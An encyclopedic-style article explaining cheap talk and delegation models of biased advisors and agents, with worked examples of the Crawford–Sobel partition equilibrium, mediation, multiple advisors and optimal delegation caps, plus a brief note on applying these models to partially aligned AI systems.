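# Cheap talk and delegation models of partially aligned advisors and agents

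## The problem of using a better-informed party whose preferences differ

Cheap talk and delegation models are economic models of situations in which a decision-maker knows less than another party whose preferences differ somewhat from hers. In a cheap talk model, the better-informed party can only send messages, which have no direct effect on payoffs, bind nobody and cannot be verified. In a delegation model, he may act himself, sometimes within limits. Both kinds of model describe how much his knowledge and his preferences each influence the decision.

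*The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) models retail investment advice. An investor has to choose how much money to put into a fund, and her advisor knows better than she does what the right amount is. He has a professional reason to tell her, since good advice brings customers back. But he also earns a commission from the company that sells the fund, typically a percentage of the money invested, so he would like her to invest somewhat more than the right amount. If the fund is a poor one, he still wants her to invest little, though slightly more than she would want herself.

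If the investor ignores her advisor, she wastes what he knows. If she lets him decide, she uses everything he knows but overinvests every time. She could compromise by listening to him and discounting his figure, but he can anticipate the discount and inflate the figure to match.

In general terms, the investor is the principal, whose interests are at stake and who initially holds the right to decide. The better-informed party is an advisor if he only sends messages and an agent if he may act. The state is a fact he sees and she does not.

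### The standard example

Much of the literature works with a single numerical example. The state, x, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Somebody chooses an action, a, which is also a number. The payoffs are:

- principal: −(a − x)²
- advisor or agent: −(a − (x + b))²

The principal wants the action to equal the state. The better-informed party, here an advisor, wants it to equal the state plus b, where b is his bias. Each has a loss equal to the square of the distance between the actual action and their preferred one. Suppose the state is 0.4 and b is 0.1, so the principal wants 0.4 and the advisor wants 0.5. If the action is 0.5, her loss is 0.01 and his is zero. If it is 0.9, her loss is 0.25 and his is 0.16, so their interests nearly align when it comes to avoiding large mistakes.

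A commission can give an advisor a constant bias. Suppose he wants the amount invested, a, to match the state, x, but also earns c for every unit invested. His payoff is −(a − x)² + ca, which is highest at a = x + c/2. The commission raises his preferred investment by c/2 in every state, so his bias is b = c/2. Ottaviani derives the same kind of bias from a fuller model, in which the investor trades off the average return on her portfolio against its variance.

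Now let the principal decide alone. She knows only that the state lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and with squared losses her best action is the average state, 1/2. Her expected loss is

∫₀¹ (1/2 − x)² dx = 1/12 ≈ 0.083.

Any other fixed choice adds the square of its distance from 1/2 to the principal's expected loss, so always picking 0.7 would give her a loss of about 0.123. The smallest loss she can expect without information in this example is 0.083, and using an advisor or an agent is worthwhile only if it brings her loss below that. For instance, an agent with complete discretion always chooses x + b, which gives her a loss of b², or 0.01 at a bias of 0.1.

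Her ignorance hurts the advisor too. When she picks 1/2, his expected loss is 1/12 + b², which is more than hers. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) shows more generally that with quadratic preferences, the principal's expected loss equals the variance that remains after she hears the message, and the advisor's equals that variance plus b². Both therefore want her to be as well informed as possible before anyone has seen the state, but their interests can conflict once he has seen it.

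### Equilibrium and commitment

Economists predict what an advisor will say and what a principal will believe by looking for an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which neither party gains by acting differently while the other does not. In cheap talk models, an equilibrium must meet three conditions. The advisor sends whichever message leads to the action he likes best, given how the principal responds to messages. The principal takes the action that is best for her, given what she believes after the message. She derives those beliefs from how the advisor actually behaves, using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence.

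A small example from Wolitzky illustrates the conditions. Suppose the state is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, the bias is 3/16, and the advisor always tells the truth and the principal always believes him. When the state is 0, the advisor wants an action of 3/16. Telling the truth gets him an action of 0, which is 3/16 away from what he wants, while claiming 1/4 gets him an action of 1/4, which is only 1/16 away. So he lies, the principal has no reason to believe him, and full honesty is not an equilibrium. If the bias were below 1/8, the truth would get him closer to the action he wants than the lie would, and full honesty would be an equilibrium. This depends on the gaps between the states. In the standard example the state can be any number from 0 to 1, so the advisor can exaggerate by exactly his bias, and any positive bias rules out full honesty. Vaguer communication can still be an equilibrium,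 with the advisor revealing only an interval that contains the state.

Talk can also fail completely. If the principal ignores every message, the advisor has no reason to make his messages informative, and if they are uninformative, she is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it exists in every cheap talk game. In the standard example, it leaves the principal with the same expected loss of 1/12 as having no advisor.

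Equilibrium analysis assumes that the principal understands the advisor's incentives and discounts his words accordingly. Ottaviani examines what happens when some clients are naive and follow the recommendation literally. If a share p of clients is sophisticated and the advisor cannot tell the two types apart, there is an equilibrium in which he recommends x + b/(1 − p). With b at 0.1 and half the clients naive, he inflates every figure by 0.2. Sophisticated clients subtract 0.2 and learn the state exactly. Naive clients overshoot by 0.2 and lose 0.04 each, four times what they would lose if every client were naive, because the advisor inflates further to offset the sophisticated clients' scepticism. The result relies on letting actions exceed 1, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Still, it suggests that much of the Crawford–Sobel kind of analysis depends on the advisor knowing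 that the principal is sophisticated.

Commitment is the principal's ability to keep a promise about how she will respond, or a promise not to overrule the agent. Suppose she tells an advisor with a bias of 0.1 that she will do whatever he recommends. He recommends 0.5. She works out that the state must be 0.4, and she would now rather do 0.4. If she can go back on her word, she will, and an advisor who expects this will not recommend 0.5. She gets his information only if she is bound to follow his recommendation, which means taking an action she knows to be slightly wrong and losing 0.01.

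The simplest way for a principal to make such a promise binding is to hand over the decision. Doing so commits him to little if he can still reverse what the agent decides. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) lists contracts, corporate charters, customs and the law as things that can give an agent a right to decide that his superior cannot take back. A principal who can commit may also delegate only part of the decision, for example by permitting any action up to a cap. Alternatively, the advisor could commit in advance to what he will disclose in each state. This arrangement, called Bayesian persuasion, allows more outcomes than cheap talk does.

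### Why the models leave out payments

Most cheap talk and delegation models rule out changing how an employee is paid, which is usually the first remedy an economist considers for a wayward employee. Ottaviani's calculations show how much the models' results depend on this restriction.

The principal can pay the advisor a fee that depends on his report. If she believes him, a slight exaggeration gains him 2b per unit, where b is his bias, so the fee must fall by 2b for each unit his report rises to keep him honest. If the fee can't be negative, the cheapest schedule that works is 2b(1 − x), where x is his report, and it costs her b on average. At a bias of 0.1, she would pay 0.1 for perfect information, but her expected loss from deciding without it is only 0.083. Paying for full honesty is therefore worthwhile only if the bias is below 1/12.

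The problem disappears if the fee can be negative, so that the advisor can end up paying the principal, and if he signs the contract before seeing the state. If he refuses, she picks 1/2 and his expected loss is 1/12 + b². If he signs and reports honestly, he loses b². He is therefore willing to pay up to 1/12 on average to sign, so the principal can get the right action every time and collect 1/12, however large the bias is.

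Excluding payments that depend on outcomes therefore needs a defence, and there are a few. Aghion and Tirole assume either that the agent dislikes income risk so strongly that only a flat wage makes sense, or that a contract cannot refer to the principal's benefit. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) study a principal who cannot commit to such payments, and show that her contracting problem then reduces to choosing the set of decisions from which the agent may pick. These conditions seem to describe many offices and committees fairly well. They fit paid financial advice less well, and Ottaviani considers fees a natural tool there. Even there, though, regulators have tried to reduce the bias directly. The British rulebook that Ottaviani cites allowed advisors to accept research and dedicated telephone lines from product providers, but not staff salaries or office equipment.

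Without payments the principal has two instruments left: whom she listens to and what she permits.

### What "partially aligned" means

Deimen and Szalay (2017) use the phrase "partially aligned" for the ideal actions of an expert and a decision-maker, and it has the same sense throughout this literature. The two parties want different things, however diligent and well informed they are. A salesman on a flat wage, by contrast, may take long lunches because good conduct goes unrewarded, and a bonus may well fix that. The investment advisor still wants x + b even though he has worked hard and knows the state exactly. His commission causes the gap, but the fund company sets the commission, so the investor has to take b as given.

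Partial alignment lies between two simple extremes. Honest talk is an equilibrium when the parties' interests coincide, but no equilibrium does better than babbling when one party's gain is always the other's loss. Wolitzky credits Thomas Schelling with noting this contrast in 1960, and says that the attempt to understand the cases in between led to the Crawford–Sobel model.

Economists and AI researchers have measured the gap in four ways:

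1. As a distance, the bias b of the standard example.
2. As a congruence share. Aghion and Tirole define congruence as the fraction of the best attainable payoff that one party expects when the other's favourite project goes ahead. If the principal's best project would earn her 100 and her congruence with the agent is 0.7, she expects 70 from his favourite.
3. As a probability of conflict, the chance that on a given decision the two parties want different things.
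4. As a probability that the other party is hostile. The principal faces someone who either shares her aims or works against them, and she does not know which.

No general formula converts one of these measures into another. A congruence of 0.7 could mean that every project the agent likes is worth 70 to the principal, or that seven in ten are worth 100 and the rest nothing. Aghion and Tirole treat the second possibility as a special case, in which congruence is the probability that both parties prefer the same project, so a congruence of 0.7 is a conflict probability of 0.3. A distance instead describes a small disagreement that occurs every time.

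The measures also differ in what the principal knows. In the standard example she knows the size and direction of b, whereas a probability of hostility describes her doubt about what kind of advisor she has. Doubt is not always bad for her. Ottaviani analyses a case where the advisor's bias is equally likely to be +b or −b and only he knows which. He can then recommend his own favourite action, and over most of the range she can follow the recommendation without adjustment, because she has no reason to shift it in either direction. When b is 0.1, she loses about 0.0087. If she knew the direction of his bias, she would correct for it, and he would stop reporting so plainly.

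### Where the models came from

The formal study of authority goes back to Simon's *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951), which examines when an employment contract is better than a sales contract and what limits the parties would sensibly place on the employer's authority. In Simon's model, the employer chooses what the worker does from a range the worker has agreed to accept. Bengt Holmström reversed these roles in work dating from 1977 and developed in *On The Theory of Delegation*, so that the principal sets the range and the better-informed agent chooses within it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, removed the principal's power to commit and asked what talk alone could convey. Aghion and Tirole then separated the right to decide from effective control over decisions, and made each party's knowledge depend on the effort spent acquiring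 it. Wouter Dessein compared asking for advice with delegating the decision in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002).

AI researchers came to these models to ask when an AI system's values are close enough to those of the people it serves to let it decide something. Much alignment research focuses more on bringing those values closer together. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, point out that people already hand decisions to imperfectly aligned parties, such as financial advisors whose fees they would rather not pay and doctors who spend less time on their case than they would like. People do this because the other party's competence outweighs the difference in values. Herrmann and colleagues also object that Aghion and Tirole, and Dessein after them, assume that the principal knows the agent's bias, which they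 consider unrealistic for AI systems. The objection is serious because nobody can yet look up a language model's bias the way an investor can ask what commission her advisor earns.

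## Advice from a biased expert: the Crawford–Sobel model

Full honesty cannot last in the standard example, because if the principal believes the advisor, the advisor adds b to every report. Discounting the reports does not restore honesty, because the advisor then wants to inflate them by b more than the discount. They never reach a discount that both would keep to.

The decision-maker can still believe the advisor if he is vague enough. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under fairly general assumptions, every equilibrium of this game is a partition equilibrium, in which the advisor divides the possible states into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true one. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof, but the theorem holds under their corrected version.

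### How vague messages become credible

Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the advisor can say only "low" or "high". At first the principal assumes that "low" means below 1/2 and "high" means above it, so her best responses are the midpoints, 0.25 and 0.75. The advisor picks whichever word leads to the action closer to x + 0.1. He is indifferent when x + 0.1 = 0.5, so he says "high" in every state above 0.4, including those between 0.4 and 0.5 that she expects him to call "low".

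When she learns this, she takes "high" to mean 0.4 to 1 and responds with 0.7, and she responds to "low" with 0.2. The point midway between those actions is 0.45, so the advisor now switches words at 0.35. She adjusts again and he switches at 0.325. The switching point keeps falling in smaller and smaller steps and converges to 0.3. With the switching point at 0.3, she responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. An advisor who sees a state of 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from each action. He prefers to say "low" in any lower state and "high" in any higher state. Neither party gains by changing, so this is an equilibrium.

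The same reasoning works at every boundary, however many intervals there are. Let the interval just below a boundary have length L and the one just above it have length M. The principal chooses midpoints, so her two actions lie L/2 below the boundary and M/2 above it. An advisor exactly at the boundary wants an action b above it. That puts him L/2 + b from the lower action and M/2 − b from the upper one. He is indifferent only if

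L/2 + b = M/2 − b, which gives M = L + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. This condition is enough for an equilibrium, because the advisor strictly prefers the higher message when the state is slightly above the boundary and the lower message when it is slightly below.

The literal meaning of the advisor's words doesn't matter. Dean (2017) notes in *Cheap Talk* that the advisor could use the names of football teams, provided both parties know which team goes with which interval.

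### How many intervals, and what they are worth

If the lowest interval has length ℓ, then N intervals have lengths ℓ, ℓ + 4b, ℓ + 8b and so on. Together they must cover the range from 0 to 1:

Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1.

The length ℓ has to be positive, so N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1. The largest whole number that satisfies this is

−1/2 + (1/2)√(1 + 2/b), rounded up.

At a bias of 0.1, the formula gives 1.79, which rounds up to two, so the advisor can convey at most two intervals. With three intervals, the lowest would have length 1/3 − 0.4, which is negative.

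The principal's loss follows from the lengths. If she knows only that the state lies in an interval of length L, her expected loss is L²/12. The state falls in that interval with probability L, so the interval adds L³/12 to her overall loss. Summing over all N intervals gives

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

She would lose 1/(12N²) if the N intervals were equally long, and the other term is the extra loss from their unequal lengths. At a bias of 0.1 with two intervals, the loss is 0.0208 + 0.01, or about 0.031. Without advice it would be 0.083, so a biased advisor with two possible messages reduces it by nearly two thirds.

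| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Interval lengths, from the bottom | Principal's loss | Share of the loss without advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023 rising to 0.263 | 0.0033 | 4% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.17, 0.33, 0.49 | 0.0132 | 16% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.333, 0.653 | 0.0263 | 32% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.0308 | 37% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26, 0.74 | 0.0352 | 42% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.0608 | 73% |
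| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.0833 | 100% |

The number of intervals only roughly indicates how much the principal learns. When the bias falls past a threshold, a new interval appears with length zero, so her loss changes smoothly even though the count jumps. At a bias of 0.04, the lowest of the four intervals covers only a hundredth of the range, and she would do almost as well with three.

When the bias b is small, her loss is close to b/3, so halving the bias roughly halves the loss. If she let the advisor decide, her loss would be b², and halving the bias would cut it to a quarter.

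Communication fails completely once the bias reaches 1/4. At that bias, an advisor who sees a state of 0 wants the principal to choose 0.25. She would choose 0 if he convinced her that the state is 0, and 0.5 if he told her nothing. Both are equally far from what he wants, so even in the state where he has least reason to exaggerate, he gains nothing by revealing it. With any larger bias, he would rather stay silent. The two parties still have a great deal in common at a bias of 1/4, since the advisor's expected loss would be 0.0625 if honest reporting were possible, compared with 0.146 without communication.

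### Why the principal learns least at the top

An advisor who wants higher actions is most precise about low states. In the two-interval equilibrium at a bias of 0.1, the message "low" narrows the state to a range 0.3 wide and leaves the principal with an expected loss of 0.0075. The message "high" leaves a range 0.7 wide and an expected loss of 0.041, more than five times as much.

High messages are less precise because an advisor with an upward bias is willing to send them in more states. If he says "low", the principal chooses 0.15, which is acceptable only to an advisor who has seen a low state. An advisor who has seen 0.5 wants 0.6 and would never say "low". Advisors who have seen a high state say "high", but so do those in the middle who want the principal to think the state is somewhat higher than it is, and she has to allow for all of them. An investment advisor on commission is therefore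 quite informative when he tells a client to put very little into a fund, but his enthusiasm could mean anything from a passable fund to an excellent one. If the bias were downward, the long intervals would be at the bottom.

The bias also has no effect on the average action. The principal chooses 0.15 with probability 0.3 and 0.65 with probability 0.7, which averages 0.5, the same as the average state. Exaggerating doesn't help the advisor raise the average action, because the principal allows for it. It does make her errors larger in both directions.

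Those errors add as much to his expected loss as to hers. His expected loss is her 0.031 plus b², or 0.041. Before seeing the state, he would therefore prefer to commit to reporting it truthfully, because she would then match it exactly and his loss would be only 0.01. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, point out that no other reporting policy he could commit to would lower his expected loss further.

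### Which equilibrium to expect

The interval formula also allows equilibria with fewer intervals than the maximum. At a bias of 0.04, there are equilibria with one, two, three and four intervals, and the principal's losses are 0.083, 0.022, 0.0135 and 0.0132 respectively. The one-interval case is the babbling equilibrium, which exists at every bias. Most of the reduction in loss comes from moving from babbling to two intervals, while moving from three to four reduces it very little.

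Economists usually assume that the parties reach the equilibrium with the most intervals. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, lists the conditions under which there is exactly one equilibrium for each possible number of intervals and both parties' expected payoffs rise with that number. The standard example satisfies these conditions, so both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, and it seems natural that they would reach it.

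Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, do not find this argument convincing. Before the advisor sees the state, both parties prefer an equilibrium with more intervals. But he speaks after seeing it, and by then he may prefer babbling. With a bias of 0.1 and a state of 0.4, he wants an action of 0.5, which is what babbling produces, while the two-interval equilibrium produces 0.65. Whenever there are several equilibria, there is some state in which babbling produces exactly the action the advisor wants.

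The usual tools for discarding implausible equilibria do not help either. They restrict what the principal may believe after a message that is never sent in equilibrium. In a cheap talk game, the advisor can babble by choosing at random from every available message, so no message is unexpected and the restrictions never apply. Joseph Farrell proposed a stricter test, which requires the principal to take certain new messages at face value. In the standard example, whenever there is more than one equilibrium, none of them passes Farrell's test.

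Chen and colleagues propose a different condition, "no incentive to separate", which rules out an equilibrium if an advisor who sees the lowest possible state would prefer to prove it if he could. At a bias of 0.1, an advisor who sees a state of 0 wants an action of 0.1. Under babbling he gets 0.5, which is 0.4 away. Proving the state would get him 0, which is only 0.1 away, so babbling fails the condition. The two-interval equilibrium passes because it gives him 0.15, which is only 0.05 away, so he would rather not prove the state.

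In the standard example, algebra shows why only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes. The advisor in state 0 wants b and would get 0 by proving the state, so he is content if the lowest action is at most 2b, which means that the lowest interval is at most 4b long. With N intervals, its length is 1/N − 2b(N − 1). This exceeds 4b precisely when 2bN(N + 1) < 1, which is also the condition for N + 1 intervals to be possible. The advisor in state 0 is therefore content exactly when the equilibrium already has as many intervals as possible.

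One reason a hypothetical wish to prove something matters is that people normally worry about an upward-biased advisor exaggerating, so his claim that the state is as low as possible ought to be believable. Chen and colleagues also let the advisor prove that the state is no higher than it is. This adds no new equilibria and removes exactly the ones that fail their condition. Letting him prove that the state is no *lower* than it is has a far larger effect. An advisor who had seen the highest state, 1, would prove it, then one who had seen the state just below would do the same, and so on down until every state was revealed.

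Their other arguments add small imperfections to the game. Suppose there is a tiny chance that the advisor always tells the truth and a tiny chance that the principal takes every message literally, or that the advisor slightly dislikes lying. As these imperfections shrink to nothing, only equilibria that pass the condition remain, provided that higher states always go with messages at least as high (if the imperfection is a dislike of lying, higher messages must also lead to actions at least as high). Without that proviso, every equilibrium can reappear in a version with finitely many states and messages. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) keeps a similar requirement but instead shows that repeated adjustment, with each party responding as well as possible to what the other is doing, leads to a single equilibrium. The boundary's move from 0.5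 to 0.3 above was a simple case of such adjustment.

The case for the most informative equilibrium is fairly good when messages have a natural order that both parties respect, as numbers and investment recommendations do, but weaker when the parties share no such language.

### A mediator, or a longer conversation

In the basic game the advisor speaks once, directly to the principal. A neutral mediator could instead hear the advisor's report in private and make a recommendation that the principal is free to ignore. A mediator who only passes reports on, or rounds them to intervals, does not improve the outcome, because the advisor could have done that himself. Goltsman and colleagues show that at any bias below 1/2 the best mediator deliberately adds noise.

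Under their formulas, when the bias is 0.1, the mediator ignores the report and recommends 0.1 about 0.8% of the time. Otherwise, the mediator recommends 0.1 for states up to 0.04, 0.18 for states from 0.04 to 0.32, and 0.66 for higher states. This rule conveys three intervals, while direct talk could convey at most two.

The noise makes the lowest interval possible. Without it, a principal who received a recommendation from the lowest interval would know that the state is between 0 and 0.04, and she would choose 0.02. An advisor who has seen 0.04 wants 0.14, so he would rather claim a higher state and get 0.18. With the noise, a few of the recommendations of 0.1 come from states anywhere in the range. That raises the average state behind such a recommendation from 0.02 to 0.1, so the principal is willing to follow it. The advisor who has seen 0.04 is now indifferent between actions of 0.1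 and 0.18. The principal loses some information to the noise, but she gains more from the extra interval.

The smallest loss any mediator can achieve is b(1 − b)/3. At a bias of 0.1 this is 0.030, compared with 0.031 from direct talk, an improvement of less than 3%. At 0.2 mediation lowers the loss from 0.061 to 0.053. At 0.25, where direct talk conveys nothing, it lowers the loss from 0.083 to 0.0625, and it continues to help until the bias reaches 1/2. A mediator is therefore useful mainly when the conflict is moderately large. For small biases b(1 − b)/3 is again close to b/3, so the Crawford–Sobel estimate barely changes.

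Blume, Board and Kawamura had already found this kind of rule when they studied messages that sometimes get lost. In their model, the unreliable channel serves as the mediator.

The two parties can get a similar effect by talking for longer. Wolitzky works through an example, due to Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, in which the bias is again 0.1:

1. The advisor says whether the state is above or below 0.2.
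2. The two of them hold a lottery that succeeds with probability 5/9.
3. If the state is above 0.2 and the lottery succeeds, he also says whether it is above or below 0.4. If the lottery fails, the conversation ends.

An advisor who has seen 0.2 wants 0.3. If he says "below", he gets 0.1 for certain and loses 0.04. If he says "above", he gets exactly 0.3 when the lottery succeeds, but he gets 0.6 and loses 0.09 when it fails. The lottery fails with probability 4/9, so his expected loss is also 0.04. The risk of a high action stops advisors in low states from exaggerating.

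The two parties can run the lottery without an outsider. Each names a number from 0 to 8 at the same moment, and the remainder after dividing the sum by 9 is the result. If one of them chooses at random, the other cannot influence the result.

The principal's expected loss from this conversation is 0.030, the same as with the best mediator. Goltsman and colleagues prove that two rounds of talk can match the best mediator at every bias up to 1/8, and that no finite conversation can when the bias is between 1/8 and 1/2. They knew of no conversation that conveyed any information once the bias exceeded about 0.354.

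### Consulting two advisors

A principal who distrusts one advisor may ask another. Suppose both advisors know the state, both want a higher action than she does, and neither sees the other's report before giving his own. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, describe a remedy that Krishna and Morgan noticed, which is for her to act on the lower of the two reports. If one advisor is honest, the other can't raise the action by exaggerating, and understating would move it further from what he wants. Both therefore tell the truth, and she learns the state exactly, however large their biases.

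This depends on the order in which the experts speak. In *A model of expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan have the principal consult two experts in sequence, with the second hearing the first's report. No equilibrium then reveals the state fully, and when both experts are biased in the same direction, the principal gains nothing by consulting the second. The lower-report rule fails here because if the first expert's report is slightly too high, the second can repeat the inflated figure, and both are better off.

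Consulting two experts who lean in opposite directions always helps, even when they speak in turn, and Krishna and Morgan show that a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can fully reveal the state. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) shows that simultaneous reports can also do so, at least if the sizes of the two biases add up to no more than half the width of the range of states. Biases of +0.1 and −0.1 easily meet this condition. The principal keeps both advisors honest by responding to any disagreement between their reports with an action that a liar would not have wanted.

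Using two experts this way can turn a small misreading into a larger error. Suppose the true state is 0.5 and the downward-biased advisor reports it correctly, but the upward-biased one misreads it and reports 0.55. The principal does not know which report is wrong. If the truth is 0.5, the advisor who reported 0.55 would gain from any action between 0.5 and 0.7, so the principal must avoid those actions. If the truth is 0.55, the other advisor would gain from any action between 0.35 and 0.55, so the principal must avoid those too. The nearest actions left to her are 0.35 and 0.7. A misreading of 0.05 therefore causes an error of at least 0.15, and possibly 0.2. With two upward-biased advisors and the lower-report rule, the same misreading would have caused no error.

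Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, looks for equilibria that survive mistakes. In Wolitzky's explanation of the test, each advisor has a small chance of observing a completely random state. The advisors therefore sometimes disagree, and the principal has to interpret their disagreements sensibly instead of believing whatever deters lying. If the decision is a single number and the biases are large enough, no equilibrium with full revelation passes this test.

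### Decisions with more than one dimension

Many decisions depend on several numbers, which lets even a single biased advisor convey more. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants a sale but does not care which good the customer buys. She will buy at most one. Her value for each good, and for buying nothing, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the seller praises both goods, she learns nothing and buys with probability 1/2. If he says which is better, she expects it to be worth 2/3 and buys with probability 2/3. He has no reason to lie about the ranking, and both gain when he reveals it.

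With two advisors the effect can be much stronger. Ambrus and Takahashi illustrate Battaglini's idea with a policymaker who divides a budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education than she does, and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. She can ask the left-wing analyst only about the military and the right-wing analyst only about education, and give the rest to healthcare. The left-wing analyst then can't influence the education budget, and he wants the same military budget as she does, so he answers honestly however much he favours schools. The right-wing analyst answers honestly about education for the same reason.

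The general method gives each advisor influence only over directions at right angles to his bias. As long as the two biases do not lie along the same line, the advisors' answers together determine the state. Battaglini concludes that full revelation is generally possible with several dimensions, however large the conflict of interest. Honest advisors could give any combination of answers, so the principal never has to punish a disagreement, and the scheme passes the test that full revelation fails in one dimension.

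However, the scheme requires every combination of answers to be feasible, and some are not, because budgets are limited and spending cannot be negative. Suppose the right division is 50% for education, 40% for the military and 10% for healthcare. If the right-wing analyst says 70% for education while his colleague truthfully says 40% for the military, the policymaker cannot follow both, because the total would be 110%. She needs a rule for such cases, and the rule may give the analysts a reason to lie.

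In the budget example, she can ask both analysts for both figures, use the lower figure for education and the lower figure for the military, and put the rest into healthcare. If one analyst is honest, the other can only change the budget by moving money to healthcare, and neither analyst wants that. This extends the lower-report rule to two dimensions. Meyer and colleagues construct a general version that works whenever full revelation is possible.

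Full revelation is not always possible. The budget rule works because both analysts agree that the worst outcome is spending everything on healthcare. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that full revelation requires such a shared worst outcome if the set of possible decisions is bounded and the biases may be arbitrarily large. If the set has a smooth edge, like a disc, two advisors share a worst outcome only when their biases point in exactly the same direction. If such a set is two-dimensional and the biases point in different directions, even tiny biases rule out full revelation when small disagreements must lead to small corrections. Ambrus and Takahashi therefore think that whether the range of decisions has limits matters more than how many dimensions it has. Under mild conditions, some information still gets through, however large the biases, unless the advisors' biases point in completely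 opposite directions.

The principal must also know which way each advisor leans, though she need not know how far. If the left-wing analyst also dislikes military spending and hides it, asking him about the military is a mistake. Meyer and colleagues allow for uncertainty about both the size and the direction of the biases. Full revelation is then possible only if it could be achieved under every pair of directions she thinks the biases might have, because her response to a disagreement has to deter lying in all of those cases at once, which gets harder the less she knows about her advisors' motives.

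Both advisors in these models also observe every aspect of the state perfectly. Wolitzky considers full revelation an extreme result and expects that, more realistically, several advisors would convey only part of what they know. There seems to be little work on that case.

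## Permission within limits: optimal delegation sets

In delegation models, unlike in cheap talk models, the principal can promise how she will respond to a message. The problem is to determine which promise she should make.

### Why every rule amounts to a list of actions

Suppose the principal commits to a rule that fixes her action for every message the agent might send. The agent knows the state and the rule, so he sends whichever message leads to the action he likes best. He cares only about which actions he can bring about, so the principal would get the same result by letting him choose from a list of those actions, called a delegation set. Any such set is also a rule, in which the agent's message names an action on the list. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, therefore treat offering a delegation set and committing to a decision rule as equivalent, provided that the rule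 does not involve chance.

Because of this equivalence, some rules that look clever achieve very little. Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the principal promises to choose an action 0.1 below the agent's report, which must be between 0 and 1. In state x the agent wants x + 0.1, so he reports x + 0.2 and gets what he wants. The discount affects him only in states above 0.8, where he would need to report more than 1. The promise therefore amounts to a cap of 0.9, the highest action he can obtain.

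The principal cannot enforce a compromise either, such as a rule that produces x + 0.05, halfway between her favourite action and the agent's. An agent who sees a state of 0.4 could claim 0.45 and get 0.5, his favourite. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano showed in 1991 that wherever the action rises smoothly with the state, it has to be the agent's favourite. Everywhere else it stays constant or jumps. The principal can therefore restrain him only by setting a cap or a floor on the actions she permits, or by leaving gaps in the middle of the range.

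The principal could also randomize, for example by tossing a coin to choose between two actions after certain messages. Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, cite two proofs that randomizing does not benefit her in the standard example.

### The best cap in the standard example

Under full delegation every action is on the list, and the principal loses b², or 0.01 at a bias of 0.1.

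In any state above 0.9, the agent then picks an action above 1, but the principal's favourite action is never above 1. A cap of 1 therefore improves every action it changes, and it lowers her expected loss to 0.0093. The case for lowering the cap further is less obvious, because in some states she does want an action between 0.9 and 1.

Call the cap c. In states below c − b, the agent's favourite lies under the cap, so he chooses it and she loses b². This happens with probability c − b. In higher states he chooses c, and she loses (c − x)². Adding up those losses over the states from c − b to 1 gives (b³ + (1 − c)³)/3, so her expected loss is

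b²(c − b) + (b³ + (1 − c)³)/3.

As the cap rises, this changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)². The rate is negative for caps below 1 − b and positive for caps above it, so the best cap is c = 1 − b. Her loss is then

b² − 4b³/3.

At a bias of 0.1, the best cap is 0.9 and her loss is about 0.0087. Half of the saving compared with full delegation comes from ruling out actions above 1, and the other half from lowering the cap from 1 to 0.9.

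The principal sets the cap below 1 because a cap of 1 would make the agent's action too high on average when it binds. He would choose 1 in every state above 0.9, and those states average only 0.95. With a cap of 0.9, he chooses 0.9 in every state above 0.8, and those states average exactly 0.9. The best cap therefore binds in states where the agent's favourite action is higher than the action she would want on average if she knew only that the state was at least as high as the one he sees.

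The cap never leaves her worse off than full delegation, even in the states where it is too low. Below 0.8, the agent does what he would do without the cap. Above 0.8, an action of 0.9 is never more than 0.1 from the state, so she loses at most 0.01, which is what she would lose under full delegation. The cap therefore either helps her or makes no difference, even if she is wrong about how likely the different states are.

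The cap requires commitment, though. When the state is 0.95, she wants 0.95 and he wants 1.05, so both would like to lift the cap. But if she grants an exception whenever he asks, he will ask in every state above 0.8, and the result is full delegation.

A floor would not help, because an agent with an upward bias already chooses actions that are too high. Gaps in the list increase the principal's expected loss. Suppose she removes all the actions within a distance g of the agent's favourite in some state. In the states just below that one he settles for the lower end of the gap, and in the states just above it he jumps to the upper end. These changes cancel out, so he still overshoots by b on average, but his actions fit the state less closely. Her expected loss in the affected states rises from b² to b² + g²/3. Holmström proved that the best list in the standard example is an interval.

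| Bias b | Best cap | States in which the agent gets his favourite | Loss under full delegation | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.96 | 92% | 0.0016 | 0.0015 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 80% | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 60% | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 50% | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 20% | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

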